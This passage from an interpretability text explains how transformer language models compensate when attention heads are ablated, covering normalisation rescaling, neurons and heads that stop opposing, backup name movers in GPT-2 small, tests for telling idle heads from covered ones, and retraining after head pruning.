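The second bracket is the logit without the head's contribution, and the first is the proportion by which the rescaling enlarges it. If a head writes 0.5 of a logit of 10 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If removing the head shortens the vector by 5 per cent, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.5/0.95 = 10, and the logit is unchanged. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer can shorten the vector by about this much.

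However, the rescaling also raises the logits of competing tokens. Suppose the best wrong token has a logit of 8 and the head added nothing to it. The margin before removal is then 2. With a ratio of 1.02, the logits after removal are 9.69 and 8.16, a margin of 1.53. The rescaling has restored 0.19 of the 0.5 lost from the right token's logit, but only 0.03 of the 0.5 lost from the margin. This kind of repair can therefore look substantial in a single logit and contribute very little to a logit difference.

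Zeroing a head's output tends to make the rescaling worse. If the final vector is q + h, where h is the head's output and q is everything else, its squared length is |q|² + 2q·h + |h|². Zeroing h removes the last two terms, and the middle one is often positive because components that promote the same token point in similar directions. Mean replacement restores the constant part of h, including its overlap with q. A resampled output also restores some length, though it is less likely than the original to point in a similar direction to q.

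Measurements on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M fit this account. On the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S/S′ was above 1 in every case when the head's output was replaced with zeros, in 98.75 per cent of cases with means, and in 90.66 per cent with resampled outputs. Zeroing another head in the same layer could raise the right token's logit even when that head had been helping, which is another way that removing a useful head can look like an improvement. The choice of replacement does not always matter, since replacing the output of one head in GPT-2 small changed the scale by similar amounts under all three methods.

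Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they call this a rough guide. They limited the percentage on each token to between 0 and 100, so negative values counted as zero. Random variation around zero would therefore also have produced a positive average.

### Neurons and heads that stop opposing

A later component may partly cancel what a head writes. If the head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, together they contribute 0.3x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the head's direct effect was x. The difference of 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call it anti-erasure, because the neuron stops erasing.

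They removed one late head in each of four models and looked in the last feed-forward layer for neurons that made up for the loss. In Llama-7B this layer has 11,008 neurons. On over 40 per cent of the tokens where the removed head had its largest direct effects, a single neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of the loss. The neurons that compensated most had often been lowering the right token's logit before the removal.

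The neurons that contribute most to the repair vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Choosing the most helpful neurons separately for each token also favours those that changed in a helpful direction by chance. Many other neurons changed slightly and partly cancelled one another, so the top few can appear to account for more than the whole layer's repair.

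Attention heads can also reduce their suppression of a prediction, and the clearest example is head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined what this head does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When they deleted all of the head's activity except this behaviour, they preserved 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions.

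The same behaviour explains why 10.7 works against the right answer in the IOI task. Once the name movers have predicted "Mary", 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so 10.7 suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to 10.7 and 11.10, by dividing the change in the two heads' direct effects by the total change in all later components.

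Suppressing "Mary" less could raise the head's contribution to zero at most, but Wang and colleagues found that the contribution of 10.7 became positive. Perhaps the head started to suppress "John" instead, which would also increase the margin in favour of "Mary".

### Heads that contribute more

McDougall and colleagues compared the weights name movers use to write their output with the weights later heads use to choose where to attend. They found that when a name mover has copied a name, backup heads attend to that name less and negative heads attend to it more. Backup heads raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

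Most backup heads must rely mainly on something in the name movers' output other than the prediction itself, meaning the part that points towards the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed only this part from the signal reaching the later heads' queries, most backup heads hardly responded. It is still unclear what they detect.

A backup head that takes over and an opposing unit that relaxes can produce exactly the same small drop. The following invented numbers are two ways of filling in case B:

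| | Removed head | Responding unit | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed opposition, intact | 2.0 | −1.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Relaxed opposition, head removed | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Takeover, intact | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Takeover, head removed | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

In both versions, the head writes 2.0 and self-repair is 1.8, so removing the head lowers the output by 0.2. With relaxed opposition, this drop correctly measures the head's net benefit to the intact model. With takeover, the head's benefit to the intact model was the full 2.0, and the drop is small only because another unit replaces 1.8 of it once the head is gone.

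### A fixed coefficient or a dormant backup?

Researchers disagree about which picture better describes real networks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that compensation is mostly a coefficient already present in the intact model. On this view, a later unit always responds in proportion to a signal from an earlier one, and removing the earlier unit changes only the strength of that signal.

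To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of just removing it. The task was to judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claim it made. In each of four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), they identified one or two feed-forward neurons that carried slightly more than half of the true–false margin. Let a be such a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner, with m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to any value v gives a "dose" of

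λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The neuron has its normal value at λ = +1 and the partner's value at λ = −1. At λ = 0, it is halfway between these values and carries no information about which of the two statements is present.

This formula also shows what ordinary removal does. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, well past the value for a false one. On the false statement it gives +4, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it. Mean replacement gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair when the two activations are close together. When Ahmad and colleagues applied mean replacement to the IOI name movers, the dose fell outside the range −1 to +1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and 8 per cent with head 9.9. Uneven doses like these could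 explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit r supported the right verdict at each dose. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much margin was lost. Their claim is that this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept "own" is what the unit contributes when the earlier signal is neutral, and the slope γ is the fixed coefficient on that signal. A unit with a negative γ contributes more as the signal weakens and is called a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma contributed −1.42 on true statements in the intact model and +0.47 when the earlier neurons had their partner values. At the neutral dose, the fitted line gives −0.33, so removing only the information in the earlier signal would have taken away most of the neuron's opposition without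 making it helpful.

Of 81 later units, two thirds of them feed-forward neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved in the same direction as the earlier signal. The proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

The 68 units passed a test of whether the slope differs from zero. A unit that switched on suddenly would also pass, so the count doesn't show that all 68 follow a straight line. Two intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues left out of the fit give better evidence of a gradual response. The lines accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at those doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted these points better, so the response is close to linear but not exactly so. It generally levels off beyond a dose of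 −1.

Another difficulty is that these are averages over hundreds of statements. Suppose that on each statement a unit stays off until the signal falls below some threshold, then switches on fully. If the thresholds are spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average response is a straight line, although the unit never responds gradually on any single statement. The averages therefore support a simple rule for the typical response, but do not rule out switching on individual statements.

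### What the IOI heads show

The evidence on whole attention heads comes from GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues varied the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on the IOI task and measured the response of ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven heads passed their test, which here also required the response to be closer to a line than to a curve. All seven had negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest, at −0.886, which is more than twice the magnitude of the other six combined.

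Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. Much of the name movers' influence on it passes through 10.7, and its response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the name movers.

The results for the backup heads are less clear. Six of the eight that Wang and colleagues listed are in layers 10 and 11, where a change in layer 9 can reach them:

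| Backup head | Where it attends | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | mostly to the repeated name | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | equally to both names | −0.084 |
| 11.9 | equally to both names | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | like a name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | −0.012 (not reliably different from zero) |
| 10.1 | like a name mover | −0.004 (not reliably different from zero) |

The heads that most resemble name movers, and so seem best suited to replace them, responded least. This is unexpected under either account. Part of the reason may be how Wang and colleagues chose their list, since a head could contribute noticeably after the removal without having changed much. The measurements also depend on which reference values are used, and with the alternative values all ten heads passed.

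The rival view is that removing a head activates backups that were dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the eight IOI backups this way, and looks for heads that become more important once a given set is removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier head may write a signal into the residual stream marking a task as still to be done, and that the first head able to do the task does it and erases the signal. If that head is missing, the signal would remain and a later head would do the task instead.

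Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for this idea. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text, so they don't act only when another head is lost. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head's output back to its own input made the head write less, as if the output also signalled that the task was complete. But Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for induction heads or for the heads that supply them with the previous token. They consider the idea speculative and think it may apply only to some tasks.

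The two views are closer than they seem. Since the weights are fixed, any response to a removal must already be possible in the intact network under either view. A dormant head can also follow the straight-line rule. If own = 0.13 and γ = −0.13, the head contributes nothing at the normal dose of +1 and 0.13 at the neutral dose, so it would look dormant in the intact model but still respond in proportion to the signal. A head with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that became the main contributors had already been slightly helpful.

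The main disagreement is about what the responding unit contributed before the head was removed, which affects how to interpret a harmless removal. If the unit was counteracting the head and now does so less, the head's direct effect overstated how much the intact model gained from it. If the unit contributed little before and now does what the head did, the small drop after removal understates that gain. In either case, the small drop does not show that the head was idle.

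In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers and all eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual removals. Either takeover or relaxed opposition could produce this excess. In both versions of the invented example, removing both units does 1.8 more damage than the sum of the two single removals. The total damage differs: it is 0.2 with relaxed opposition and 2.0 with takeover.

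The evidence does not yet show which description is right for most heads in current models. Ahmad and colleagues studied a one-word verdict in four models, but they varied neurons there rather than whole heads. Their test on heads covers only ten heads in one small model. Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text and larger models, but they measured only what a head writes directly to the output. If a head prepares information for later heads, it could be replaced in ways that this measure would miss.

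## How to test whether an unneeded head is idle or covered for

If removing a head does little harm, the head may be idle, or other components may be covering for it. Further measurements on the same frozen model can often tell these cases apart:

| Measurement | Idle head | Covered head |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct effect in the intact model | zero | usually not zero |
| 2. Removal together with possible substitutes | no more damage than removing the substitutes alone | more damage than the separate removals add up to |
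| 3. Search for heads that matter more after the removal | finds none | finds the substitutes |
| 4. Removal with the responding heads held at their intact outputs | still little damage | damage appears |
| 5. Removal of all comparable heads except this one | the ability disappears | some of the ability remains |

All five have exceptions, so it is risky to rely on only one of them.

### The direct effect in the intact model

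The cheapest measurement needs no removal. The experimenter runs the intact model, takes the vector h that the head adds to the residual stream where the answer is due, and computes

direct effect = h · (u_right − u_wrong) / S

Here u_right and u_wrong are the directions from which the model reads the logits of the two answers, and S is the scale factor of the final normalisation. If a head has a large direct effect but removing it does little harm, the head is not idle. In the IOI task, where GPT-2 small has to pick the correct name from two, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the three name movers, whose removal does little harm, together contribute 2.52 towards a logit difference of 2.57.

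A direct effect of zero is much weaker evidence that a head is idle. The head may write nothing useful to the output and still supply information that a later head depends on, as the heads that feed induction heads do. The formula also covers only one pair of answers at one position. Averaging over many prompts can hide a head that matters on only a few.

A backup head may also write very little until another head is removed. Head 10.6 of GPT-2 small contributes 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 once the name movers are removed. In the intact model it already places 29 per cent of its attention on the right name, which hints at its backup role.

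### Removing the head together with its possible substitutes

If two sets of heads A and B can stand in for each other, removing both should do more damage than the separate removals suggest. Write Δ(A) for the fall in the logit difference when the set A is removed. The quantity of interest is the excess,

excess = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, A is the three name movers and B the eight documented backup heads:

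| Heads removed | Sum of single removals | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group looks important on its own: removing one lowers the difference by 0.28, and removing the other lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the two group effects combined and 0.63 more than the sum of the effects of removing each head separately. For a random set of eleven heads, removing them together did about as much damage as the separate removals added up to, so the excess does not come simply from removing eleven heads at once.

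The excess shows that the two sets overlap in what they can do. It doesn't show which set was doing the work before the removal, because it stays the same if A and B are swapped. The direct effects in the intact model show that it was mainly the name movers, which write 2.52, while the backups write only 0.57.

A negative excess can mean that one head supplies the input another needs. Removing either one breaks the same path, so removing both does little extra harm. Positive and negative excesses can cancel when a set contains both kinds of pair.

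This arithmetic can be badly misleading when applied to losses instead of logits. Suppose two heads each add 1.5 to a logit difference of 3.0, and nothing compensates for removing either. With only two possible answers, the loss is 0.049 in the intact model, 0.201 without one head and 0.693 without both. Removing either head alone adds 0.153, but removing both adds 0.645, more than twice the sum of the two separate increases. An experimenter looking only at losses would wrongly conclude that the heads back each other up. Accuracy has the same problem, often more severely. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids it by using logit differences.

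The joint removal still leaves about half of the original 2.57, so other components must be supporting the answer. When the name movers are removed, the combined direct effect of the eight documented backups rises by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39. The backups therefore account for only about half of the heads' response. Part of the rest presumably comes from the negative name movers. Any joint removal that leaves out some of the responding heads will understate how much other heads compensate.

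### Finding the heads that gain importance

For most tasks, nobody has a list of likely substitutes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes finding them by measuring how much each remaining head matters in the intact model, measuring it again after removing the first set S, and ranking the heads by the increase.

To measure how much a head matters, the method records the change v_i that its removal causes in the logit of each token i in the vocabulary. The size of the effect is

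E(v) = average over prompts of Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²

where p_i is the probability the intact model gave to token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all logits, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The weights mean that changes in very unlikely tokens hardly count. The score of head u is then

score(u) = E(effect of removing u after S is gone) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model)

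The method can be used without the right answers to the prompts. For GPT-2 small, it takes the intact run plus 283 more passes over the calibration prompts, two for each of the 141 remaining heads and one with only S removed.

The reason for measuring twice is that measurements of single heads in the intact model can miss a backup completely. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small artificial model whose logits are

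z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b] w

Here z₀ is a fixed set of logits and w is a fixed direction. q is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 otherwise, and b is the activation of a backup head, which is normally 1. Another head, n, is equally active but does not appear in the formula.

In the intact model q = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup therefore changes nothing, and the slope of the logits with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The same is true of n, so no score based only on a head's own activation, slope and removal effect in the intact model can distinguish the two heads. Once the main heads are removed, the bracket equals b, and removing the backup removes the whole signal, while n still has no effect.

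The proof shows only that such a case is possible; real backups may not be this well hidden. It also doesn't cover measurements that compare heads with one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers. This ranking used only the intact model, and it found the IOI backups almost as well as the new score did.

A second result explains what the increase consists of. With only one head s in S, the change in u's effect is the excess from joint removal, calculated for every logit:

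effect of removing both − effect of removing u − effect of removing s

With three heads in S, the change also includes interactions of u with pairs of them and with all three. Measuring u's effect before and after removing S captures the total without measuring each combination. The higher-order terms make little practical difference in this task. A version using only pairwise interactions found the backups nearly as well, but needed 567 passes.

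#### How well the score finds the IOI backups

The usual summary of such a ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen one that is not a backup. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1.

| Ranking | Result on the eight documented backups |
|---|---|
| Damage from single removals | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
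| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Outputs that vary with those of the name movers | 0.93 |
| Increase in effect (the new score) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* applied the same before-and-after comparison to the best gradient-based score, the result rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

Despite the figure of 0.941, a short list of the top-scoring heads would miss some backups. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top twenty. Part of the reason may be that E squares the effects before subtracting them. If one head's effect on a logit difference grows from 1.0 to 1.1 and a backup's grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the squares increase by 0.21 and 0.24. The two heads therefore get similar scores, even though only the backup has changed its role.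 Using the ratio of each head's two effects instead of the difference put all eight backups in the top twenty, although the two full rankings did not differ significantly.

The test is also partly circular, because the original IOI study chose the eight backups by how much they contributed once the name movers were removed. That could favour any score that involves the same removal. To check this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* used the intact model alone to make a second list of heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but write little. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original one. On the second list, the new score reached 0.983 and single removals reached 0.444.

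#### Removing the wrong heads first

Removing any three heads disturbs the model, and that alone might make other heads more important. To test this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal did and in how far it shifted the output. With these sets removed instead, the score found the IOI backups with a probability of only about 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than guessing. So the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much harm their removal does.

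Rescaling by the final normalisation does not explain the result either. When the normalisation scales were held at their values from the intact model, the backup heads kept about four fifths of their increase and the ranking improved to 0.983.

A gain in importance does not prove that a head responded to the removal. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are on the list of eight but come too early in the model to respond. Removing them can still do more damage once the name movers are gone, for example because name mover 10.0 is no longer there to compensate. Whether a head's response protects the output is a separate question.

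### Holding the responding heads at their intact outputs

To test whether other heads are covering for the ones that seem unneeded, the experimenter records every head's output in the intact model, then removes the seemingly unneeded heads while holding the suspected substitutes at their recorded outputs. The substitutes contribute as much as before but cannot adjust to the removal. If this does more damage than removing the same heads while the substitutes are free to adjust, the substitutes had been compensating for the loss.

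Holding the backup heads at their intact outputs separates the loss of their compensation from the loss of what they were already contributing, which joint removal combines. After the name movers are gone, also removing the eight backups does a further 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 of damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, holding them at their intact outputs instead does 0.57. The remaining 0.45 comes from losing what the backups were contributing before the name movers were removed.

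The 0.57 is also well below 1.11, the rise in the backups' direct effects. Other heads could still respond, and probably made up for some of the loss.

#### An exact account of the damage

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) combine this test with a formula that divides up the response. They used IOI prompts and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name and sorted the other components into two groups. One group contains copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name already predicted, and the other contains all remaining heads and feed-forward layers.

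Let a_i be the direct effect of component i, always computed with the intact model's final scale factor. The logit difference m is then the sum of all the a_i plus a remainder that depends on the normalisation. Writing Δ for the change caused by the removal,

Δm = Δ(removed heads) + Δ(suppression heads) + Δ(all other components) + Δ(remainder)

The first term is the loss of what the removed heads wrote. Call this loss the deficit D, so the term equals −D. The second is the suppression release R, which is positive when the suppression heads oppose the right answer less. The third is the backup response B, and the last is the normalisation term N. The harm H is the fall in m, so H = −Δm, and

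H = D − R − B − N

Components that work against the answer after the removal make R or B smaller, or even negative. H can then exceed D.

To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues removed enough of each model's retrieval heads to produce a deficit of about 0.8, scaling the last head down partway where necessary. They used 1,000 prompts to choose which heads to remove and which backup heads to hold, then measured the results on 2,000 others so that chance responses in the first set would not inflate the result.

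| Change in logit difference | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit D | 0.797 | 0.851 |
| Suppression release R | 0.583 | 0.076 |
| Backup response B | 0.161 | 0.144 |
| Normalisation N | 0.120 | 0.049 |
| Harm H with all responses free | −0.067 | 0.581 |
| Harm with backup heads held | 0.078 | 0.878 |
| Harm with backup and suppression heads held | 0.728 | 1.018 |

In the smaller model, removing the retrieval heads slightly increased the logit difference, so the removal alone would make these heads look useless or even harmful. When Gupta and colleagues prevented both groups from responding, the logit difference fell by 0.728, out of a deficit of 0.797. In the larger model, about two thirds of the deficit reached the output even when nothing was prevented from responding.

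The release of suppression accounts for 0.51 of the 0.65 difference in harm between the two models. The intact 410M model has about 1.1 logits of suppression that can be relaxed, compared with only 0.2 in the 12B model. The backup response is almost the same in both. In the 410M model, other heads cancel much of the retrieval heads' direct effect, so that effect is considerably larger than their net benefit.

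Holding heads fixed cannot by itself distinguish a backup that takes over from an opposing unit that opposes less. In both versions of the earlier invented case B, it shows the full loss of 2.0.

#### When only some of the responding heads are held

The 1-billion-parameter model shows why it matters to hold every important group. In that model, one head provided at least 90 per cent of the attention heads' positive response on the selection prompts. Holding it at its intact output raised the harm only from −0.226 to −0.125. Holding the suppression heads as well raised the harm to 0.815, even though their contribution had barely changed when nothing was held. They probably suppressed less once the main backup head could not respond, and so covered for the loss in its place.

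Backup heads can also reduce the harm even when the total response across heads is small. In the 12B model, the changes in all the other attention heads' direct effects added up to 0.07, but holding the 34 selected backup heads fixed increased the harm by 0.30. Some heads probably helped the right answer while others hurt it, and changes in the selected heads also affected later components.

The harm can exceed the deficit when heads are held fixed. In the 12B model the harm was 1.018 and the deficit was 0.851, so the components that were still free to change must have lowered the logit difference by about another 0.17. In the 2.8B model the harm was 1.770, twice the deficit. The removed heads may have been supplying information to later components as well as writing to the output. The harm in this test is therefore the effect of removing heads when certain responses are prevented, which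 may differ from the heads' direct effect.

For the same reason, the group of heads that causes the most damage when held is not necessarily the best list of backups. In GPT-2 small, after the name movers were removed, holding eight random heads caused damage of 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37, and holding the eight that *Conditional Co-Ablation* scored highest caused damage of 0.90. Holding a list ranked by change in direct effect caused damage of 1.62. That list often included head 10.7, a negative name mover, which helps hide the damage by suppressing the right answer less but doesn't take over the lost function. Holding this head keeps its suppression at full strength.

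Gupta and colleagues also tested what the backup heads respond to. They left the retrieval heads running but removed those heads' output from the input of the selected backups. The backups then hardly responded, or contributed slightly less. The backups therefore seem to react to wider changes that follow a full removal, not just to the missing signal.

### Leaving only one head on

The last test is to switch off all comparable heads except one, as Michel and colleagues did within single layers, and measure what that head can do without the others.

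*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used both this test and single removals on a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The model had to give the third image's label. Since the labels were random in every example, it could only succeed by copying the label that followed the matching image. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads.

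The trained model was right 99.99 per cent of the time. Removing any single head of the second layer made almost no difference, except for Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Yet several heads did well when only one was left on, even though the single removals suggest that seven of the eight are dispensable and Head 3 nearly so. Head 3 alone reached about 98 per cent, as did the other seven together. How well a head did alone was closely related to how strongly it attended to the right label.

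The model survived the loss of Head 3 without any other component compensating. Heads in the same layer cannot react to one another, and this model has no later layer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the heads' contributions are additive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heads together contribute a logit difference of 8, of which the strongest contributes 4. Removing that head halves the difference, but with two possible answers the probability of the right one only falls from 0.9997 to 0.982. Such a head is neither idle nor covered by self-repair. Removing it shrinks the model's margin, but accuracy doesn't change as long as the right answer still has the higher logit.

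Singh and colleagues warn that removing heads one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss parts of a network that do perform the function being studied. Leaving only one head on has the opposite bias, because the intact model may not depend on a head that can do the task alone. This test can also make a useful head look useless if it removes the head's inputs. The experiment kept those inputs by switching off heads only in the second layer.

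The study also trained new models with only one second-layer head active from the start. All of them learned the task, though more slowly. That result is about what a network can learn with less capacity, so it does not show what each head did in the original model.

#### Five induction heads in larger models

In language models, choosing which heads count as comparable becomes a serious problem. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) tested how well six models copy repeated sequences of random tokens. Wang measured copying as the difference between the average loss on a sequence's first appearance and on its repetition. In each model, Wang removed the five heads with the strongest induction-like attention by fixing their outputs at the mean.

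| Model | Share of copying lost without the five heads |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% |

Removing the five heads never eliminated copying, so they cannot be the only way the models do it. Wang describes the small losses in GPT-2 medium and large as compensation. These losses could equally mean that the intact models were already using more than five induction heads, as five is a very small fraction of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large. Holding the other heads at their intact outputs would help to tell these explanations apart, but the experiment did not include this test.

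The study also grouped heads by how well the outputs of one match the inputs of another, judged from the weights alone. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 contained all five induction heads, along with head 4.11, which supplies them with the previous token:

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Share of copying lost |
|---|---|
| Head 4.11 alone | 1.9% |
| The 24 other heads of the group | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and those 24 | 72.9% |
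| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Removing a random set of 30 heads from the same layers typically gives a loss of only 1.9 per cent, so the group matters for copying. Head 4.11 would look almost idle if tested alone, but removing it after the 24 others raises the loss from 13.5 to 72.9 per cent. This suggests that some of the 24 can do its work, although the measure uses losses, so some of the jump could come from the curvature described earlier.

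With those 25 heads off and the group's five induction heads still on, only 27 per cent of copying survives, probably because the induction heads no longer receive the information they need. The losses from switching off the 25 heads (72.9 per cent) and the five induction heads (60.8 per cent) add up to far more than the 94.7 per cent lost when all 30 are off, as one would expect if the two sets include successive steps of the same path.

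In some of the other models, removing random heads did too much damage for a clean comparison. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads outside the group reduced copying by 63.5 per cent, about as much as removing the five induction heads did.

### Choosing the heads and the text

All of these tests except the direct effect depend on which heads the experimenter chooses. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the search for backups starts from a set of heads that someone else has already identified. A partial set can be enough, since starting from only one of the three name movers gave a result of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. One unrelated head added to the three name movers lowered the result to 0.92, and four lowered it to 0.74.

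Testing every combination of heads is impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. With the name movers removed, there are about three trillion ways to choose eight of the remaining heads. Experimenters can therefore never fully prove that a head is idle, though finding one set of substitutes is enough to show that it is covered for. The best available evidence for idleness is that the head still does nothing after experimenters remove every plausible substitute, on every kind of text that matters.

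The search is also much less well tested outside the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared its scores with the damage from holding individual heads fixed, using four kinds of head and several prompt forms. The average correlation was positive but only 0.12. In eight other models, it removed ten high-scoring heads along with the four strongest induction heads. This did more damage than removing ten random heads along with those four in all eight models, but it did more damage than removing the next ten strongest induction heads with them in only five.

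Most of the detailed evidence comes from prompts built from templates or repeated random tokens. These prompts make it easy to define a right answer and a matching wrong one, but they may use an unusually small or regular part of the model. A result on them can show that a head is covered for on those prompts without showing what it does in ordinary text.

A different task shows how much can remain unclear without the further tests. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well a model's internal representations of the word predicted people's judgments of how related its meanings were. They then disabled attention in heads that attended from the ambiguous word to the clarifying word, by setting those heads' query and key weights to zero.

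The effect was about 30 times larger in Pythia-14M than in Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads. In the larger model, it was clearest in the first twelve layers and had disappeared by the last, where the intact model did best. Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads' functions overlap. Later layers might have responded to the missing information, or they might already have been getting it by another route. If they responded, holding their heads at the outputs they had in the intact model should make the damage reappear in the last layer, whereas finding another route would require removing heads together.

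## How to remove heads and retrain, and how much performance returns

Only retraining a network after removing a head can show whether it could learn to work without that head. The performance loss that remains after retraining, R, is measured against an unpruned model given the same extra training. R depends on several decisions that do not arise when the weights stay fixed.

### What the experimenter has to decide

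The timing of head removal affects what an experiment can show. Training a network without the heads from the start shows what the task requires. If they are removed from a finished model instead, the experiment tests whether the remaining weights can take over functions the heads had learned. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compares models that lack the heads from the start with models that lose them partway through pretraining.

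Methods also differ in how they choose the heads to remove. Voita and colleagues use training itself to select them. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, remove heads at random. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, go further and build networks mainly from the parts that pruning by importance score would remove.

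The experimenter also decides which weights may change and how much training they get, and training budgets differ so much that results are hard to compare. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, let every weight of their pruned Llama models change, but train on only about 1.5 million tokens from each dataset. Li and colleagues train for about 1.2 billion tokens after a removal, roughly 800 times as many. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, retrain a pruned image classifier for up to 120,000 steps, after training the unpruned one for at most 20,000.

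### Gates that close during training

Voita and colleagues started from a trained English-to-Russian translation transformer with 144 heads, 48 for each of the three kinds of attention. They put a gate on each head and continued training with a penalty on open gates.

The obvious penalty is the number of gates that are not exactly zero. But training adjusts parameters by following slopes, and this count has no useful slope: moving a gate from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves it unchanged. Voita and colleagues therefore made the gates random. For each batch of training sentences, the program draws every gate from its own adjustable distribution. This starts as a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, which the method stretches slightly beyond both ends. Any value below 0 then becomes exactly 0, and any value above 1 becomes exactly 1. The probability that a gate is closed now varies smoothly with the parameters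 of its distribution, so training can minimise

translation loss + λ · Σ [1 − P(gate i is closed)]

The sum is the expected number of heads that are at least partly open, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, closing a gate lowers the total loss when it raises the translation loss by less than 0.01. Removing a head may raise the translation loss by 0.05 at first but by only 0.005 once the other weights have adjusted, and its gate can then close. The method therefore selects heads that the network can learn to do without, which may include heads it was using.

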